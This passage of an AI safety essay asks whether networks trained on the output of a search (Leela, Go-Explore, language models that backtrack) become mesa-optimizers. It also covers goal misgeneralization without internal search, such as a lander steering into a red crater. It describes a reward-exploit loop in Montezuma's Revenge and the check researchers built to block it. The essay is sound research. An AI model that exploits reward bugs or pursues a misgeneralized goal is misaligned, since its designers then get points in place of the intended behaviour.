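Training a network on the results of a search could also teach it to search. The chess network Leela is a good test because its training targets come directly from a tree search. Sandmann and colleagues explain that the search explores possible moves in each position of Leela's training games, and training pushes the network's probability for each move towards that move's share of the search's visits. If 600 of the search's 800 visits went through a knight move, the target for that move would be 75%.

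These targets contain only a number for each available move, not lines of play. Jenner and colleagues still found that the network represents moves it will make later. So a network can learn to look ahead without training on the steps of a search or its failed attempts. This weakens one reason to expect that Go-Explore's network doesn't plan, which is that its recordings leave out nearly all the failures.

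However, the two networks learned from very different material. Chess has far too many positions for a network to store an answer to each, while Go-Explore's network practised ten routes through the same rooms. It is also unclear whether the search targets caused Leela's look-ahead. The Sokoban network learned to plan without such targets, so chess itself may reward look-ahead enough for a network to learn it without them.

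A more recent case is DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly by reinforcement learning. It sometimes identifies a mistake in its written reasoning and changes its approach, which Bush and colleagues compare with the way their Sokoban network revises its plans. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning helped models that already backtracked in their text to discover new ways of solving problems, while models that didn't backtrack had limited or mixed gains. Reinforcement learning may therefore develop a habit of searching that models learned in earlier training, more than it creates one.

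A model can also search without writing text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studied a language model that does its intermediate reasoning in its activations. At every step, Cui and Ye decoded how probable the model considered each answer to a multiple-choice question. The probability first spread over several answers, and then one became the most probable. In 32% of cases the model later switched away from this answer, usually to the correct one, and accuracy in these cases was 34% higher than in the rest. When Cui and Ye replaced the wrong answers with implausible ones, the exploratory phase shortened by 54%. The model clearly considers alternatives, but changing its preference among a few given answers is much simpler than comparing routes.

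Models that reason in text work under almost the opposite conditions to a network on a fixed map. They face a new question each time, so a stored answer is seldom enough. They can write more when a problem is harder, and the text serves as memory. Hubinger and colleagues' conditions predict search in these models. Finding it there supports their account but doesn't make search on a single Atari map much more likely.

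It isn't settled whether such a model counts as a mesa-optimizer. A model that tries several ways of making 24 from four numbers is searching, but the criterion for success came from the prompt. The safety concern is about a criterion that training put in the weights, and backtracking alone doesn't show that a model has one.

Training on the results of a search can make search less necessary. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) describes a language model that first learns from examples when to backtrack, then uses this ability to search for answers. Further training on the results improves the answers it gives without searching. Go-Explore's routes are more like these results than the backtracking examples, since each is a finished solution with the search left out.

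### What success implies

A route can be easy to follow even when a sparse reward makes it hard to find, so the difficulty of the game is a poor measure of how much the network computes.

A rough calculation shows that a high score is weak evidence that a network plans. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that the network plans, and expects a planner and a network that has only learned a route to reach a high score equally often. The score should then leave the estimate at 5%. If the planner had a 90% chance of reaching that score and the route-learner had a 45% chance, the estimate would rise to about 10%. Success on a map the network has never seen would be stronger evidence. If the planner had a 90% chance of succeeding there and the route-learner had a 1% chance, the estimate would rise to about 83%. It should rise less if general habits could also solve the new map.

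There is a mathematical result about what success can imply, but it concerns agents that can pursue many goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal as input, such as a sequence of up to $n$ states to reach. The agent may fail somewhat more often than the best possible agent, by a margin $\delta$. They prove that its choices then determine a model of the environment. Where $p$ is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, the error in the model's estimate is at most

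$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an optimal agent, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle sequences of 51 goals. With sequences of three, the limit is 0.5, which is too loose to be useful. In the proof, the agent chooses between pairs of goals, and its first actions show which goal in each pair is more likely to succeed.

This method doesn't apply to Go-Explore's final network, which takes no goals. The network in policy-based Go-Explore takes goals, but only one cell at a time, and the theorem requires sequences of at least two. The original proof also assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never acts at random, which would exclude most Atari agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions but still requires the agent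 to pursue a variety of goals.

Even an agent covered by the theorem might not be a mesa-optimizer. The proof shows that someone could extract a predictive model from the agent's choices, but it doesn't show that the agent uses such a model to compare plans.

### Wrong goals without a search

A network that doesn't search may still do something its designers don't want. Soon after Hubinger and colleagues published their definition, Abram Demski argued in *Selection vs Control* that it leaves out some powerful systems. He separates selection, in which a process tries many options and outputs the best, from control, in which a system gets one path through the world and corrects its course along the way. A heat-seeking missile is a controller that may follow its target by formula without comparing plans, in which case it would have no objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Demski thinks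 such systems could be severely misaligned, but not through a planned betrayal.

*Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* goes further and argues that humans don't meet the definition, because people usually consider only a few options and have no explicit function for scoring them. It also gives an example similar to Montezuma's Revenge, in which a small network in a game with keys and chests moves towards any key it sees and otherwise follows the wall. Those two rules explain everything the network does, though an observer might conclude that it wants keys and searches for ways to get them.

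One reply in the discussion of that essay compares three prisoners. One thinks about escape all day, one for an hour a day, and one never. The second lives much like the third, but a prison architect should worry about him almost as much as about the first. By the same reasoning, a network that follows habits in most rooms and plans in a few could matter as much as one that always plans. A researcher who found no planning in the first room could not assume there was none in the others.

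A follow-up essay, *Malign generalization without internal search*, describes how a simple policy could competently pursue the wrong thing. Suppose a lunar lander trains in a simulator where the landing pad is always red. It could learn to fire its thrusters unevenly whenever red ground is to one side, and to descend when red is directly below. If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the lander will steer accurately into the crater without ever comparing possible landings.

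Hubinger agreed in reply that such cases are possible in simple environments. He still thought a system would probably need optimization to be capable enough to pose a serious risk, though he said he was quite uncertain. The disagreement is partly about how much a system can do with learned habits, and the Atari agents show that it can do more than one might expect. However, their habits cover only one small environment, in which they practised for years of game time.

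The lack of variety in fixed maps makes a learned planner less likely, but it also leaves more room for a wrong goal, which the argument about search doesn't cover. Training can't distinguish between two goals that always coincide. Hubinger and colleagues make this point about mesa-optimizers, but it applies to learned habits too. In Montezuma's Revenge, the first key is always in the same place, so going to the key and going to that place earn the same reward. If somebody moved the key, an agent that had learned to go to the place would arrive at an empty spot, which is a fairly harmless failure. An agent that had learned to approach anything shaped like a key could do worse, since it would walk into a key-shaped trap.

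### GowU's reward bug

External search can go wrong in a similar way, because it looks for points rather than the kind of play people intended. While running GowU on Montezuma's Revenge, Mhammedi and Cohan found a previously undocumented bug in the middle room of each level, where a skull rolls along a platform. If Joe jumps left from the right-hand rope and touches the platform while carrying a key, the key disappears and he receives a reward. The first room's key then reappears, so he can fetch it and repeat this forever without leaving the level.

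GowU is particularly vulnerable to such a loop because it clones its highest-scoring copies of the game, so one exploit could spread to every copy.

Mhammedi and Cohan blocked it with a hand-built check that runs whenever a copy earns points. The check compares a 20-by-20-pixel patch of the screen with stored pictures of the middle room. If they match and there was sudden movement near the rope in the last four frames, the program treats the copy as dead and replaces it with a clone of another. The check works only for this bug, and the researchers could write it only after they had found the problem.

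This is some evidence that faults are easier to find in a search record than in a network's weights. The paper can show the bug in five consecutive frames, in which Joe visibly gets a reward where there is no door. Someone who had only the weights would first have to work out which of them produce the jump. A score-based search also tends to preserve exploits, because it keeps the highest-scoring histories.

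The record is far from complete, however. The 100 searches on Montezuma's Revenge used up to 40 billion frames in total, or about 21 years of play, so no person could watch them all. GowU also deletes the histories of copies it has abandoned. Mostly the successful routes remain, and a fault that lost points would probably not appear in them.

People can also find faults by watching a network play, without access to its weights or a search record. Montezuma's Revenge has another exploit, a well-known one in which the player stays in a treasure room and repeatedly collects 1,000 points. Mhammedi and Cohan's test program detects this from the list of rewards alone, and discards any game in which a network earns exactly 1,000 points 30 or more times in a row. A fair comparison would therefore include recordings of play as well as weights and search records. Nobody appears to have tested which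 of the three reveals faults soonest.

The network could learn to exploit the middle-room bug even if the search record showed no sign of it. The check for the bug applies to the copies used in the search. The network trains on the game's original rewards, which still include the points from the bug, so PPO could rediscover the trick by trial and error. A network may also inherit faults from a search without learning to search. In the discussion of *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, the essay's author suggests that the network in AlphaZero, a game-playing program trained like Leela, might fail in ways similar to a search because it learned to imitate a search's results.

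To tell from a record which behaviour is a fault, a person also has to know how the game is supposed to work. The GowU networks that wait for the first room's key to reappear also return to the same place repeatedly, but Mhammedi and Cohan call this a feature of the game. They blocked the other loop because the points came from touching a platform.
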